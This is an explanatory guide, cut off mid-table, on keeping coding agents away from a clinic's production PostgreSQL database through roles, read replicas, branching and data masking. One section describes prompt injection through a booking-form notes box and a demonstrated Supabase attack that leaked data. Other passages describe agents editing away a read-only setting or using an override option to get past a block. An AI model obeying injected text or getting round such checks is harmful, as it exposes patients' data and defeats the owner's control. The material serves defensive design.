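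The owner should revoke a credential at the service that issued it, because deleting the file that contains it might leave a copy in a backup or in a session transcript saved by Claude Code. According to Railway, deleting an API token takes effect immediately. After the user revokes a program's OAuth access, its existing access tokens can keep working for up to an hour.

If the owner needs a production credential on the laptop for other work, the agent's settings can help hide it. In Claude Code, the owner can turn on the sandbox, list the credential files and variables to block, and avoid exempting tools that are signed in to production. In Codex, the owner can exclude `DATABASE_URL` by name if it holds the production database's connection string. Running the agent under a separate user account with its own home directory is safer because the operating system keeps the agent out of the owner's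 files.

Finally, the owner can check the result from inside the agent's session by making harmless requests that should fail, such as asking Railway for the production project's name. Railway returns the status code 200, which normally means success, even when it refuses a request for lack of permission, and puts the refusal in a separate `errors` field. A script that checks only the status code would wrongly report that the agent still has access.

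The owner has to repeat the audit after installing new tools. Railway, for example, offers a one-line command that installs its command-line tool and sets up the MCP server and a login for coding agents. If the owner runs it and signs in with the production account, the agent can once again delete the live database.

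## What does a read-only database role prevent, and what does it leave open?

After the audit, the agent on the clinic owner's laptop has no login for the production database, which will eventually make a problem harder to diagnose. If a therapist finds two patients booked for ten o'clock, for example, the cause is probably in the production data, and the dozen invented patients in the development database may not reproduce it. The owner could let the agent look at the production data through a read-only database role. The session could still pass the test for separation, because the test covers only actions that change production.

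### Creating the role

Suppose the production database is called `booking`, its tables are in a schema called `public`, and a role named `booking_owner` owns them. The clinic's owner logs in as an administrator and runs five statements:

1. `CREATE ROLE booking_reader LOGIN PASSWORD 'a-long-random-one' CONNECTION LIMIT 3;` creates an account that can log in and hold up to three connections at once. PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE* lists more powerful options, such as `SUPERUSER` and `CREATEROLE`, which the account lacks unless the statement includes them.
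2. `GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE booking TO booking_reader;` lets the account connect to this database. PostgreSQL allows every role to do this by default, so the statement matters only if somebody has removed the default.
3. `GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO booking_reader;` lets the account look up tables in the schema.
4. `GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO booking_reader;` lets it read every table that exists at that moment.
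5. `ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE booking_owner IN SCHEMA public GRANT SELECT ON TABLES TO booking_reader;` lets it read tables that `booking_owner` creates later.

None of these statements forbids anything; PostgreSQL refuses `DELETE FROM appointments` because nobody gave `booking_reader` the `DELETE` permission. Only the owner or a superuser can do anything with most new objects until somebody grants permission, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual. Nobody can give `booking_reader` permission to alter or drop a table by accident, because PostgreSQL has no such permission. That right belongs to the table's owner, according to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*.

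Default privileges for future tables are easy to get wrong because, according to PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES*, they apply only to tables created by the role named in the statement, or by the role running it if none is named. Suppose the default was set for another role, and the clinic's deployment pipeline logs in as `booking_migrator` and creates a `reminders` table. The agent can then read everything except `reminders`, and an owner who doesn't understand the error may well give it a more powerful login.

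If the clinic adds a `treatment_notes` table next year, a statement that grants read access to future tables by default will let the agent read it from the first day. The clinic might do better to leave out that statement and grant access to each new table by hand. The built-in role `pg_read_all_data` is broader still. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, its members can read all tables in all schemas, which could include one that holds password hashes.

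### Ownership and membership

Revoking write permissions from `booking_owner` doesn't make it safe for the agent, because a table's owner can always grant those permissions back to itself and can drop the table without them. A superuser ignores permissions altogether. Owner access is a common problem on hosted databases, where the connection string the customer copies often belongs to the owning role, as with `neondb_owner` in Replit's sample string.

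If somebody fixes the error about `reminders` by making the agent's role a member of the owner's, with `GRANT booking_owner TO booking_reader`, the agent can drop every table. Adding `WITH INHERIT FALSE` stops `booking_reader` from using the owner's permissions automatically, but a separate option, `SET`, is on by default and lets the agent take on the owner's powers by running `SET ROLE booking_owner`. Turning off `SET` but leaving inheritance on isn't safe either. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a member who inherits from a role that owns objects may be able to get full access by manipulating those objects. The simplest rule is that the agent's role shouldn't belong to any role that owns or can write to anything.

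Postgres Pro's *Predefined Roles* describes three built-in PostgreSQL roles that can read files, write files or run programs on the database server, and warns that they bypass the database's own permission checks. Another built-in role, `pg_signal_backend`, can end other users' sessions, so an agent with that role could disconnect the clinic's website without changing a row.

A PostgreSQL role has the permissions granted to it directly, to the roles it belongs to, and to `PUBLIC`, which means every role. Revoking a permission from `booking_reader` therefore has no effect if the role gets that permission through `PUBLIC`. The owner can check a table's permissions by running `\dp patients` in psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program. The line `booking_reader=r/booking_owner` means that `booking_owner` has granted `booking_reader` permission to read. The letters `a`, `w`, `d` and `D` would mean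 permission to insert rows, update rows, delete rows and empty the table. A line with nothing before the equals sign applies to `PUBLIC`.

### Four arrangements that people call read-only

A product or a colleague may describe the agent's access as read-only without meaning that it uses a role like `booking_reader`.

| Arrangement | What enforces it | Can the agent's session change it? |
|---|---|---|
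| A role without write permission | PostgreSQL's permission checks | No, unless it can use another role or login |
| A session set to read-only transactions | PostgreSQL, as long as the setting is on | Yes, with one command |
| A read replica | The replica server, which refuses changes from every role | No, but the same login may work on the main database |
| A tool that filters queries | The tool's own code | Possibly, by editing the tool's settings or using its login directly |

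When the session setting `default_transaction_read_only` is on, new transactions cannot change ordinary tables. They also cannot run any `CREATE`, `ALTER` or `DROP` command, according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*. But the agent can turn the setting off for its own session, which is why postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings, calls it "not really a security setting" in *default_transaction_read_only*. PostgreSQL prevents a transaction from switching to read-write after its first query, as Eisentraut and Lane (2016) discuss in *SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE affects SET TRANSACTION READ ONLY*, but an agent with its own connection can start another transaction.

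The setting can still prevent accidents. Wisp's agent ran the Prisma command only to inspect production, but the command wiped the database. If Wisp had made read-only transactions the default for that login, PostgreSQL would probably have refused to drop the tables. The agent would have had no reason to turn the setting off, because it wasn't trying to write anything.

A replica is stricter because no session can turn off `transaction_read_only` there. But a PostgreSQL replica normally copies the main database's roles and passwords along with its tables. If the agent logs in to the replica as `booking_owner`, it can reach the main database with full powers by changing the hostname in the connection string. The agent should therefore use `booking_reader` on the replica too.

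A filtering tool has to infer from a query's text what the database will do, for instance by accepting only queries that begin with `SELECT` or `EXPLAIN`. That rule would allow `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM appointments`, which deletes every appointment. `EXPLAIN` normally shows how PostgreSQL would carry out a command without running it, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the command as well. PostgreSQL will still reject the deletion if the tool logs in as `booking_reader`, but not if it logs in as `booking_owner`.

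### Functions that write for a reader

A query that begins with `SELECT` can call a function that deletes rows. Normally a PostgreSQL function runs with the permissions of the role that calls it, so the deletion would fail for `booking_reader`. But a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's permissions. Programmers use these functions to allow one narrow operation without giving the caller wider access.

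Suppose the clinic's website uses one called `cancel_appointment`, and `booking_owner` owns it. The agent is investigating the double booking and runs this to see what it returns:

`SELECT cancel_appointment(4127);`

The appointment disappears. The owner never gave `booking_reader` permission to call the function, but PostgreSQL lets every role call new functions by default.

The consultancy CYBERTEC recommends removing that default for `SECURITY DEFINER` functions and allowing only the users who need them, in CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL*. At the clinic, the owner would revoke `EXECUTE` on `cancel_appointment` from `PUBLIC` and grant it to the website's role. The owner can do the same for functions that don't exist yet:

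`ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE booking_owner REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTIONS FROM PUBLIC;`

According to the PostgreSQL documentation, this statement has no effect if someone adds `IN SCHEMA public` to match the one for tables, because settings for one schema can add permissions but can't remove those granted globally.

A replica would also have prevented the appointment's deletion, because it blocks the deletion no matter who owns the function. This is a good reason to combine a replica with a read-only role, even though the two seem redundant.

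### Queries that slow the live site

On the main database, the agent's queries use the same processor, memory and connections as the website. Suppose the clinic has 800 patients and 40,000 appointments. If the agent leaves out the condition that matches appointments to patients, PostgreSQL pairs every patient with every appointment and produces 32 million rows, and patients trying to book may have to wait.

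A small query can also cause trouble if the agent reads `patients` and leaves its transaction open. PostgreSQL then keeps a light lock on the table, which allows other reads and bookings but blocks a migration that adds a column to `patients` until the transaction ends. Later queries on the table queue behind the migration, so a forgotten session could freeze the site during a release.

The limit of three connections reduces the damage. PostgreSQL can also cancel slow queries and close idle transactions after a set time, though the agent can change those time limits for its own session. Sending the agent's queries to a replica keeps most of the load off the main database.

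### Reading personal data

`booking_reader` can read every patient's name and phone number, and restoring a backup can't undo a breach of their privacy. Unless the model runs on the clinic's own computer, the rows the agent reads go to an outside company as part of the conversation, and they may also stay on the laptop in a saved transcript.

The agent rarely needs all of it. To investigate a double booking, it needs the times and therapists but probably not the patients, so the owner could limit its access to certain columns:

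`REVOKE SELECT ON appointments FROM booking_reader;`
`GRANT SELECT (id, starts_at, therapist) ON appointments TO booking_reader;`

According to PostgreSQL's documentation, if a role has permission to read a whole table, revoking its access to one column has no effect. The owner has to revoke the permission on the table and then grant access to only the columns the agent may read. The agent also shouldn't have access to `patients` for this task. If it needs realistic names to test a page, a masked copy of the data is better than the live table.

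Read access can also turn into write access. Many applications store API keys or password-reset codes in their databases. If the agent can read a working reset code for the clinic's administrator, it could log in to the website as the administrator and cancel appointments there. A role that can read a table containing such secrets may therefore fail the test for separation, even though PostgreSQL blocks all its writes.

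### Text written by strangers

Anyone can fill in the clinic's booking form, which might include a box for notes to the therapist. A stranger could use that box for prompt injection, writing instructions that tell an AI to collect the patients' phone numbers and send them somewhere. When the owner later asks the agent to check this week's appointments, the query returns the stranger's text. The model receives it in the same conversation as the owner's request and may follow it.

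The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The attack needs all three, so if the agent can read the stranger's note but can't send anything out, the phone numbers stay in the session.

General Analysis, a security company, demonstrated such an attack on a test database at Supabase. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (bilharmer, 2025), a post on Supabase's blog, recounts how the attacker's text told a developer's agent to read private data and write it into a field the attacker could see, so the data leaked through the database itself. According to the post, no Supabase customer had reported a leak of this kind. At first, bilharmer wanted to dispute the demonstration's setup, but then accepted it as realistic because vibe coders "are developing on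 production databases".

Willison notes that read-only access blocks this way of sending data out, but he still considers the risk enormous. A coding agent can usually send data out in other ways, such as making a web request from the command line, pushing a file to a public repository or sending an email. A read-only role doesn't block these, so the owner would also need to restrict which outside addresses the agent can contact.

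If the agent can read only the `id`, `starts_at` and `therapist` columns, its query returns no patient details that could be stolen and no text that strangers wrote in the notes box.

Supabase's tool server also wraps query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions in the data. bilharmer reports that this and other guardrails reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and concludes that agents should never connect directly to production data.

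### Read-only options in Supabase's and Neon's tool servers

Supabase's tool server includes one tool that runs any SQL and another that applies migrations. In its current documentation, Supabase lists three settings that the user adds to the server's web address:

- `read_only=true` runs all queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user.
- `project_ref=abc123` limits the agent to one project and removes the tools for managing the account.
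- `features=database,docs` turns on only the named groups of tools.

Supabase's read-only option is stronger than a text filter because PostgreSQL checks the queries. It also disables the server's other tools that make changes. Supabase's list of these tools includes `apply_migration`, `pause_project` and `merge_branch`, which applies migrations from a development copy to production. A read-only database user alone wouldn't stop an agent from pausing the project.

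Supabase recommends making the agent's access read-only and limiting it to one project, and its setup page can fill in both settings. If the user enters the address without them, the agent can write, and it can reach every project in the organisation. Limiting the agent to one project protects the live database only if development and production are separate projects. If the clinic has just one Supabase project, the agent still has access to the live database.

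The read-only restriction is set in the server's address, and the login may still allow writes. Anyone who creates their own OAuth application for the server currently has to grant it write access to every available scope. An agent that can edit its own configuration file could delete `read_only=true` from the address, and the next connection might then allow changes. The owner can prevent this by keeping the file where the agent can't edit it, or by signing in with an account that has no access to the production project. Supabase advises using the server only with development data, and turning on read-only mode if real data is unavoidable.

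In read-only mode, Neon's tool server offers only the tools whose definitions set `readOnlySafe` to true, according to Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix*, a copy of notes from Neon's repository. The notes tell developers to look for hardcoded access levels and to test both OAuth tokens and API keys, which suggests that at least one way of signing in had ignored the user's read-only choice. Removing tools from the list doesn't restrict the SQL that a remaining tool can send, so a server of this kind still needs a read-only role or transaction behind its query tool.

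### Roles between reading and ownership

The clinic's website has to write rows, but it doesn't need to change the structure of the database. A role for it, `booking_app`, needs the same access to the database and schema as `booking_reader`, plus two more permissions:

`GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO booking_app;`
`GRANT USAGE ON ALL SEQUENCES IN SCHEMA public TO booking_app;`

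PostgreSQL grants permissions on sequences, the counters that number new rows, separately from permissions on tables. `GRANT ALL` on the tables would let the role empty them with `TRUNCATE` and attach triggers to them.

If the agent had to repair live rows, `booking_app`'s permissions would be much safer than the owner's. Prisma's reset would fail because it has to drop tables, which `booking_app` can't do. But a `DELETE` command without a condition would still remove every row, which is almost as bad for the patients as dropping the table. The owner can often narrow the permissions further. If the agent only has to mark duplicate bookings as cancelled, `GRANT UPDATE (status) ON appointments` plus read permission would be enough. The agent could still mark the wrong appointments, but it couldn't delete them.

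Changes to the structure need a separate role that only the deployment pipeline can use.

| Role | Who uses it | Rows | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `booking_reader` | The agent, when investigating a live problem | Reads | No changes |
| `booking_app` | The website | Reads and writes | No changes |
| `booking_migrator` | The deployment pipeline | Reads and writes | Changes |

The clinic's owner makes `booking_migrator` a member of `booking_owner`, and each migration begins with `SET ROLE booking_owner`. New tables then belong to `booking_owner`, so the default permissions set up for `booking_reader` apply to them. If a migration leaves out that line, its tables belong to `booking_migrator` and the agent can't read them. Nobody needs to log in as `booking_owner` any more, so the clinic's owner can remove its login right.

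The pipeline can hold `booking_migrator`'s password where the agent can't read it, or use a short-lived credential if the hosting company offers one. The agent can still write migration files, so somebody has to read them before the pipeline runs them.

### When `ALTER ROLE` locks the application out

An agent can take a website down without touching its data by changing the database password the website uses. On 2 April 2026, contact1576 (2026) reported on Replit's forum that an `ALTER ROLE` command had locked an application out of its database for more than ten hours. The author has since deleted the post's text, and its title, *Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE*, is weak evidence on its own that an agent was responsible.

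A similar post, *Locked out of Replit-provisioned Neon database, production app down*, gives more detail but attributes the lockout to the user, who had accidentally changed the password with `ALTER ROLE` and then lost the new one. The application handled more than 1,000 active medical and legal cases. Its data was intact, but Neon told the user that only Replit could reset the password. The two posts may describe the same outage, in which case it is unclear who ran the command.

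A password change can also fail when the hosting company provides the agent. In *Production Postgres password rotation produced unrecoverable pg_authid mismatch*, a Railway customer describes changing a production password through Railway's agent. The agent reported success, but the database then rejected the new password and four others the customer tried.

These accounts are a good reason to withhold `CREATEROLE`, the permission to create and manage other roles, from any login an agent uses. Withholding it isn't enough, because PostgreSQL lets every role change its own password. If the agent shares `booking_app` with the website, it can lock the website out by changing that password, even if it can't alter any tables. So the agent needs its own login even when it needs the same permissions as the website. If it changes the password for `booking_reader`, it locks out only itself, and patients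 can still book appointments.

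## What does database branching give an agent?

With a read-only role, the agent can investigate the clinic's double booking but can't test a repair, and the development database has no double bookings to test one on. A database branch is a separate, writable copy that shares unchanged storage with its parent database. On a branch, the agent can test its repair on a copy of the clinic's real appointments without changing the live ones.

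### How copy-on-write works

PostgreSQL stores tables in blocks called pages, 8 kilobytes each by default, so one page holds many patients' records. A copy-on-write branch refers to its parent's pages and takes up new space only when data changes. Neon's branches work this way, including the ones behind Replit's publishing preview.

According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, a branch starts as a pointer to its parent's state. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of branching databases, explains that this pointer marks a position in the write-ahead log, where PostgreSQL records every change. Neon's storage servers can use the log to rebuild any page as it stood at a given position.

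Suppose the clinic's production database is on Neon, and the owner creates a branch at noon:

1. Neon records the noon position in production's log. It copies no rows, so this takes seconds however large the database is.
2. The branch gets its own PostgreSQL server and connection string.
3. The agent reads the `patients` table on the branch. Neon supplies the pages as they stood at noon, from the storage that the branch shares with production.
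4. The agent changes a phone number. Neon saves the change for the branch alone, and production keeps the old number.
5. At 12:05 a patient books on the live site. The booking goes into production's log after the noon position, so it doesn't appear on the branch.

The branch has its own server, so a badly written query on it doesn't slow down the booking site. The first read of a database page can be slow, though, because Neon may have to replay log records to rebuild it.

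Supabase uses the word "branch" differently, to mean a separate PostgreSQL server with production's current table structure (*Branching Without Git Is Now The Default*). By default, the branch leaves out production's rows and uploaded files to protect sensitive data. Developers who use Supabase's GitHub integration can add sample rows from a seed file. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Supabase among the systems that clone databases without copying data, but a default Supabase branch has no production rows to share.

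### How much storage branches use

Suppose a business with a 100 GB database gives each of 20 agents a branch, and each agent changes 1% of the data.

Branches: 100 GB + 20 × 1 GB = 120 GB

Full copies: 100 GB + 20 × 100 GB = 2,100 GB

This idealised illustration omits retained history. According to Neon's *Branching*, old log records count towards storage until they leave the restore window, which was one day by default in July 2025. A forgotten branch also makes Neon keep the old data that the branch depends on, even after production has replaced that data.

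The 1 GB estimate also assumes that the changed rows are stored together. If each page holds 100 rows and an agent updates 1% of all rows at random, the chance that a page has no changed row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent changes about 63% of the pages. A system that saved a whole new page for each changed page would need 63 GB for that branch instead of 1 GB. Neon saves changes as differences, so it probably needs much less.

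Migrations can use a lot of storage because adding a column and filling it in may rewrite every row of a table. Agents made this kind of change repeatedly in a software development test by Ang and colleagues. Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage after completing only a quarter of the steps, while Dolt, a database designed around Git-style versions, used 93.1 MB. Neon's storage reports were too coarse for more than a rough comparison.

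Creating a branch takes almost no space. Gou and colleagues cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds using 314 KB, while copying its rows into a new table took 115 seconds and 34 GB. They ran this test on MatrixOne, a database made by the company that employs six of the paper's seven authors.

### Repairing the double bookings

Suppose the agent discovers that nothing in the clinic's database prevents two patients from booking the same therapist at the same time. It writes a migration to add a rule:

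`CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_per_slot ON appointments (therapist, starts_at) WHERE status <> 'cancelled';`

This works on the development database. Production has 40,000 appointments, including four pairs that already clash, so PostgreSQL would refuse to create the index there. With a branch, the agent can discover this before the release:

1. A script that the owner controls creates a branch of production, names it `agent-double-booking` and sets it to expire the next day.
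2. The script gives the agent a login that works only on this branch.
3. The agent runs the migration and PostgreSQL rejects it. The agent finds the four clashes and adds a statement that cancels the later booking in each pair. The script resets the branch to match production, and the agent runs the whole migration again, this time successfully.
4. The agent starts a copy of the website that uses the branch, tries to book an occupied slot and gets an error message.
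5. The agent submits the migration file for review. The owner sees that one of the four clashes is next Thursday and has the receptionist phone the patient.
6. The script deletes the branch.

The second step is easy to get wrong on Neon. A branch includes its parent's database roles, with the same passwords by default, according to Neon's *Protected branches*. If the script gives the agent the branch's `booking_migrator` login, the agent can also use it to log in to production.

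The owner can prevent this by marking production as protected, which makes Neon generate new passwords for its roles on each new branch. This requires a paid plan. Without one, the script can change the branch's password before giving the agent the branch. Databricks, which owns Neon, says that changes to roles and permissions on one branch don't affect the others. The script should also check the password after each reset.

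In the fourth step, the copy of the website also needs the branch's connection string. Prisma's *Environments* warns that if an application reads `DATABASE_URL`, how separate its preview is depends on the value set for that preview. If the owner creates a branch but leaves the production address in that variable, the agent will test double-booking on real patients' data.

### Running the migration again on production

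Deleting the branch also deletes the agent's repairs. Production still has four clashes and no index, and the deployment pipeline has to run the migration there. This is different from merging code, where the merged files contain the finished work.

The agent could easily leave part of the repair out of the migration. If it had cancelled the four bookings by hand and submitted only the `CREATE UNIQUE INDEX` command, the index would have worked on the branch and failed on production. Resetting the branch before the final test removes the manual changes, which exposes this mistake.

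Production also changes while the owner reviews the file. Suppose a fifth clash occurs that afternoon. If the migration cancels the later booking in every clashing pair, it will cancel this one too, even though nobody has phoned the patient. If it lists the four appointments by ID, the fifth clash will remain and the migration will fail because PostgreSQL can't create the index. Failure is safer, as long as the migration runs as one transaction, so that PostgreSQL undoes the four cancellations.

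When a developer opens a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, Supabase automatically creates a preview branch and runs the project's migrations on it. When somebody merges the request, Supabase runs the new migrations on production. But a branch without production data wouldn't reveal the clinic's four clashes unless the seed file included one. To undo a migration, the developer corrects the file, deletes the branch and reopens it. According to Supabase's *Working with branches*, the reopened branch starts from the seed file again, without any other data changes made before the deletion.

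Some databases can merge rows. Ang and colleagues credited only Dolt with full support for both comparing and merging branches. Gou and colleagues built a system that merges two branches by comparing each with the state they started from. If the agent cancels appointment 4127 on the branch while the live site moves it to Friday, both have changed the same row, and the user can choose to stop the merge, keep the live version or take the branch's version.

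A merge could also create a new double booking. The branch might add one patient at ten o'clock on Monday while the live site adds another at the same time. A row-by-row comparison finds no conflict because the bookings are in different rows. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that changes to separate rows can together break a rule that neither breaks alone, and list this as an unsolved problem. Their merge also requires both branches to have compatible structures, so it couldn't replace the migration if the agent had added or removed a column.

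### Branches that copy personal data

In the Hacker News thread *Branching with or Without PII*, a reader asks whether a Neon branch clones all the production data, and a Neon engineer replies that creating a branch copies no data. This is true of the storage but could mislead someone worried about privacy, because an agent on the branch can read all 800 patients' names and phone numbers. The agent can also read any password-reset codes that still work on the live website, so the session may fail the test for separation, as it may with a read-only role.

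The owner can create a schema-only branch, which has the tables and columns but no rows. The owner can also mask the data by replacing personal details with invented ones before the agent gets access.

| Kind of branch | What the agent can read | Does the new index fail, as it would on production? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every patient's details | Yes |
| Masked | Real appointment times with invented names and numbers | Yes, if the masking leaves times and therapists alone |
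| Schema-only | No rows | No, because an empty table has no clashes |

For this repair, a masked branch is the best choice. But masking can hide other problems. If it gives every patient an invented phone number, including the one who never gave one, a migration that makes phone numbers required will pass on the branch and fail on production. The masking should leave empty values empty. It should also remove or replace the notes to therapists, since patients may have written anything there.

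Masking reduces the storage savings because it rewrites the rows it hides. Rewriting 10% of the 100 GB database separately on each of the 20 branches would add 200 GB. Masking one branch and creating the agents' branches from it would add only 10 GB, bringing the idealised total to 130 GB. The agents mustn't be able to create branches themselves, or they could make an unmasked one from production.

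### A management key that can delete the parent

The owner's script needs an API key to create and delete branches. Neon's *Manage API Keys* describes personal, organisation and project-scoped keys. All of them stay valid until somebody revokes them, and none is limited to a single branch. The narrowest, a project-scoped key, can't delete the project or create more keys, but Neon's command-line tool warns that it can "change and delete everything inside that project". Production is in the same project as the agent's branch, so a key that can delete the branch can normally delete production too.

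Neon says a new key has even broader access by default, covering everything the user's account can reach in every organisation, unless the user adds an option to narrow it. A sample command in Neon's documentation creates such a key and saves it to `.env`, where a coding agent can easily find it.

Marking production as protected also helps, because Neon then refuses to delete or reset it. However, Neon says a user can remove the protection and then delete the branch, and a key that can change everything in the project may be able to do the same. Protection would stop an agent that confused two branches, but it might not stop one that treats the refusal as an error to work around, as agents did when Prisma's error messages named the option for overriding a block.

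A separate project for the agents would be safer but cost more. According to Neon's *The building blocks*, branches share storage within a project, so the second project would need its own full copy of the data. With the earlier figures, the total would be 100 + 100 + 20 = 220 GB, still about a tenth of what 20 full copies would take up. The owner could also mask the second copy once for all the agents.

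The other option is to keep the key away from the agent. A credential broker could hold the key, let the agent create branches of a masked copy and delete branches whose names begin with `agent-`, and refuse all other requests. The agent would receive only a connection string for its branch.

### Emails and payments

A branch isolates only what is in the database. Suppose the clinic's website keeps unsent reminders in a table, and a background program emails them every few minutes. If production has 40 unsent reminders when the script creates a branch, the branch has the same 40. If the agent then runs the background program to test the site, and the program has the live email key, 40 patients get two reminders each. Deleting the branch doesn't recall the emails. If the agent charged a patient's card during a test, deleting the branch would remove the record of the payment but wouldn't refund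 it.

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, call database branching "necessary but not sufficient" because a single web request can also start background jobs, call outside services and write files. Their prototype, Checkpoint-lite, also copies an agent's files and running programs. In preliminary tests, it saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. It can't copy an email company's servers, so they suggest that outside services offer their own versions or that agents work with simulated services.

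*TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a stricter approach for agents that act before knowing whether their actions will be needed. The system keeps the agent's changes in a private copy until it accepts them, and blocks any action it can't postpone, such as sending data over a network. The clinic's owner can get much of this protection by giving the branch a test key for the email service and blocking the session's other outgoing connections.

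### Agents that try many alternatives

The clinic's agent needs one branch for an afternoon, but some researchers expect agents to use far more. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents using Neon created 20 times more branches than people did and undid their work 50 times more often. They don't give the counts or explain how they measured this.

Their experiments give a reason for the behaviour. They had two small language models write database queries to answer questions from a public benchmark, and success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as the models made more attempts. Those queries only read data, so the attempts couldn't interfere with each other. But an agent that tries several repairs to the clinic's appointments changes the data, so it needs a fresh copy of the database for each attempt. Otherwise the second attempt will start from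 the results of the first.

Ang and colleagues tested whether existing databases could support this. Their benchmark repeatedly creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. Each cycle counts as one step, and each system had two hours per workload. Neon and Dolt got furthest overall.

| Workload | What the agents do | Steps | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
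|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Five agents change tables and test features | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | One agent searches past transactions for the cause of an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Ten agents try different corrections | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Ten agents extend the most promising of many plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | A thousand agents each play out one possible future | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

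Neon's main obstacle was its hosted service's limit of 20 live branches, each of which has its own server. Dolt runs all its branches on one server. It created branches about 25 times faster than Neon, but its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated, and were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. The comparison somewhat favours Dolt on speed because the researchers ran it on their own machine and reached Neon over a network.

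The failure reproduction workload is closest to the clinic's problem. Suppose the owner knows that the database was correct on Monday and that one of the next 1,000 transactions caused a fault. The agent creates a branch from Monday's state, replays the first 500 transactions and checks for the fault. If it finds none, the cause is in the second half, and the agent repeats the search there. Both systems could run this search, which needs at most ten branches because each one halves the number of transactions that could be the cause.

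Five months later, Gou and colleagues ran the same kinds of workload on MatrixOne, with about 47 million rows. MatrixOne finished four of them 8 to 19 times faster than Dolt. In the simulation with 1,000 agents, MatrixOne finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt hadn't finished after two hours. These are the developers' own results. Their tree search had five agents taking 20 steps each, a tenth of the original workload, so it doesn't establish that MatrixOne would have completed the full search. With 1,000 agents, most of the time was spent running their queries on shared hardware, and creating the branches took little of it.

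## What does separation cost the people who build with agents?

Branches, read-only roles and separate databases all create work, and the people who do it are often not the ones who chose the design.

Much of the evidence about these costs comes from complaints on Replit's forum. Few users would start a thread to report that publishing went smoothly, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common problems are. They also don't measure whether agents work more slowly or fail more often with narrower permissions. Measuring that would require an experiment in which agents attempted the same tasks with broad and narrow credentials, counting both the agents' time and the time people spent on failed releases.

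### Learning that there are two databases

Separation is hardest on novices. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a self-described noob had built an accounting application with Replit that beta testers were using. The user remixed the application to add a large feature safely in the copy, but some of the copy's changes appeared in the original's database. The user had been making changes "almost recklessly" for a while before finding another post explaining that a remix used the original's database.

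The same user had already tried to create separate databases by following a guide to Neon. They expected their existing data to appear in the new database, but they lost data from the old one and had to roll back.

The first mishap happened because the databases weren't separate, and Replit now gives each remix its own database. The second happened because a beginner had to set up the separation. Automatic separation removes that job, but the customer still has to understand the result. The user in *Development Database?* was fairly careful, and had been trying to remember to export each table before the agent changed it. A new development label on live data then left the user unsure where the production data was.

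Error messages can be just as confusing. In *I need help with Production*, a user with little coding skill and no paid plan couldn't publish because Replit had "failed to check for database diff" and an endpoint was disabled. The only fixes this person could think of cost money. Replit explains elsewhere that a disabled endpoint means the database's server is off and that the customer should look for an "Unpause database" button, which the error message doesn't mention.

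### Keeping data and structure aligned

A customer who has seen an application work in development may expect its data to appear in production too. The user in *Database Sync after deployment* thought they had loaded some starting data, found it missing from production and asked for a quick way to compare the development and production databases. A reply explained that Replit can copy rows only when it first creates the production database.

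The clinic's owner would have a similar problem after adding a table of therapists' working hours. The live site needs those rows but not the dozen invented patients, and comparing table structures doesn't show which rows to copy. The owner needs a seed script, a short program that adds a chosen list of rows to a database. A professional probably wouldn't think of writing one as extra work, but a novice may not know that such scripts exist.

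Professionals have trouble when they and the platform both manage the database's structure. One developer in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. The developer said the gap was intentional because the project's own migration files would create the 13 missing tables at the next release. The project also set `ignoreDatabaseMigrations = true`, which was supposed to keep Replit from making the changes itself.

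Replit's publishing screen still prompted the developer to resolve the differences. The developer didn't know whether clicking Submit would override the setting. If it did, Replit might create the 13 tables first, and the project's own files could then fail because the tables already existed. The developer asked Replit but hadn't heard back when they posted.

The table counts don't show whether the gap was harmless. Production could be missing exactly 13 tables, or it could be missing 20 and have 7 old ones that development no longer has. The developer said the databases had gone out of sync for unknown reasons and worried that publishing would duplicate some tables or recreate old ones. Somebody would have to compare the tables by name before clicking Submit.

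### Turning a text column into an enum

The developer in that thread who wanted to convert a text column to an enum has worked with databases since 1989 and loved letting Replit's agent change the database directly. The column held live data, which made the conversion harder.

Suppose the clinic's `appointments` table has a text column called `visit_type`, and the owner wants to allow only three values. The agent first creates the list:

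`CREATE TYPE visit_kind AS ENUM ('first', 'follow-up', 'home');`

Then it tries to change the column:

`ALTER TABLE appointments ALTER COLUMN visit_type TYPE visit_kind;`

PostgreSQL refuses, even if every value is on the list, because it doesn't convert text to an enum automatically. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a change like this needs a `USING` clause, which specifies how to compute the new value from the old one:

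`ALTER TABLE appointments ALTER COLUMN visit_type TYPE visit_kind USING visit_type::visit_kind;`

This works in development, where the agent made up all the appointments and used consistent values. It may fail in production, where the receptionist has typed visit types by hand for years and may have entered the same type in different ways.

| Value of `visit_type` in production | Appointments | On the list? |
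|---|---|---|
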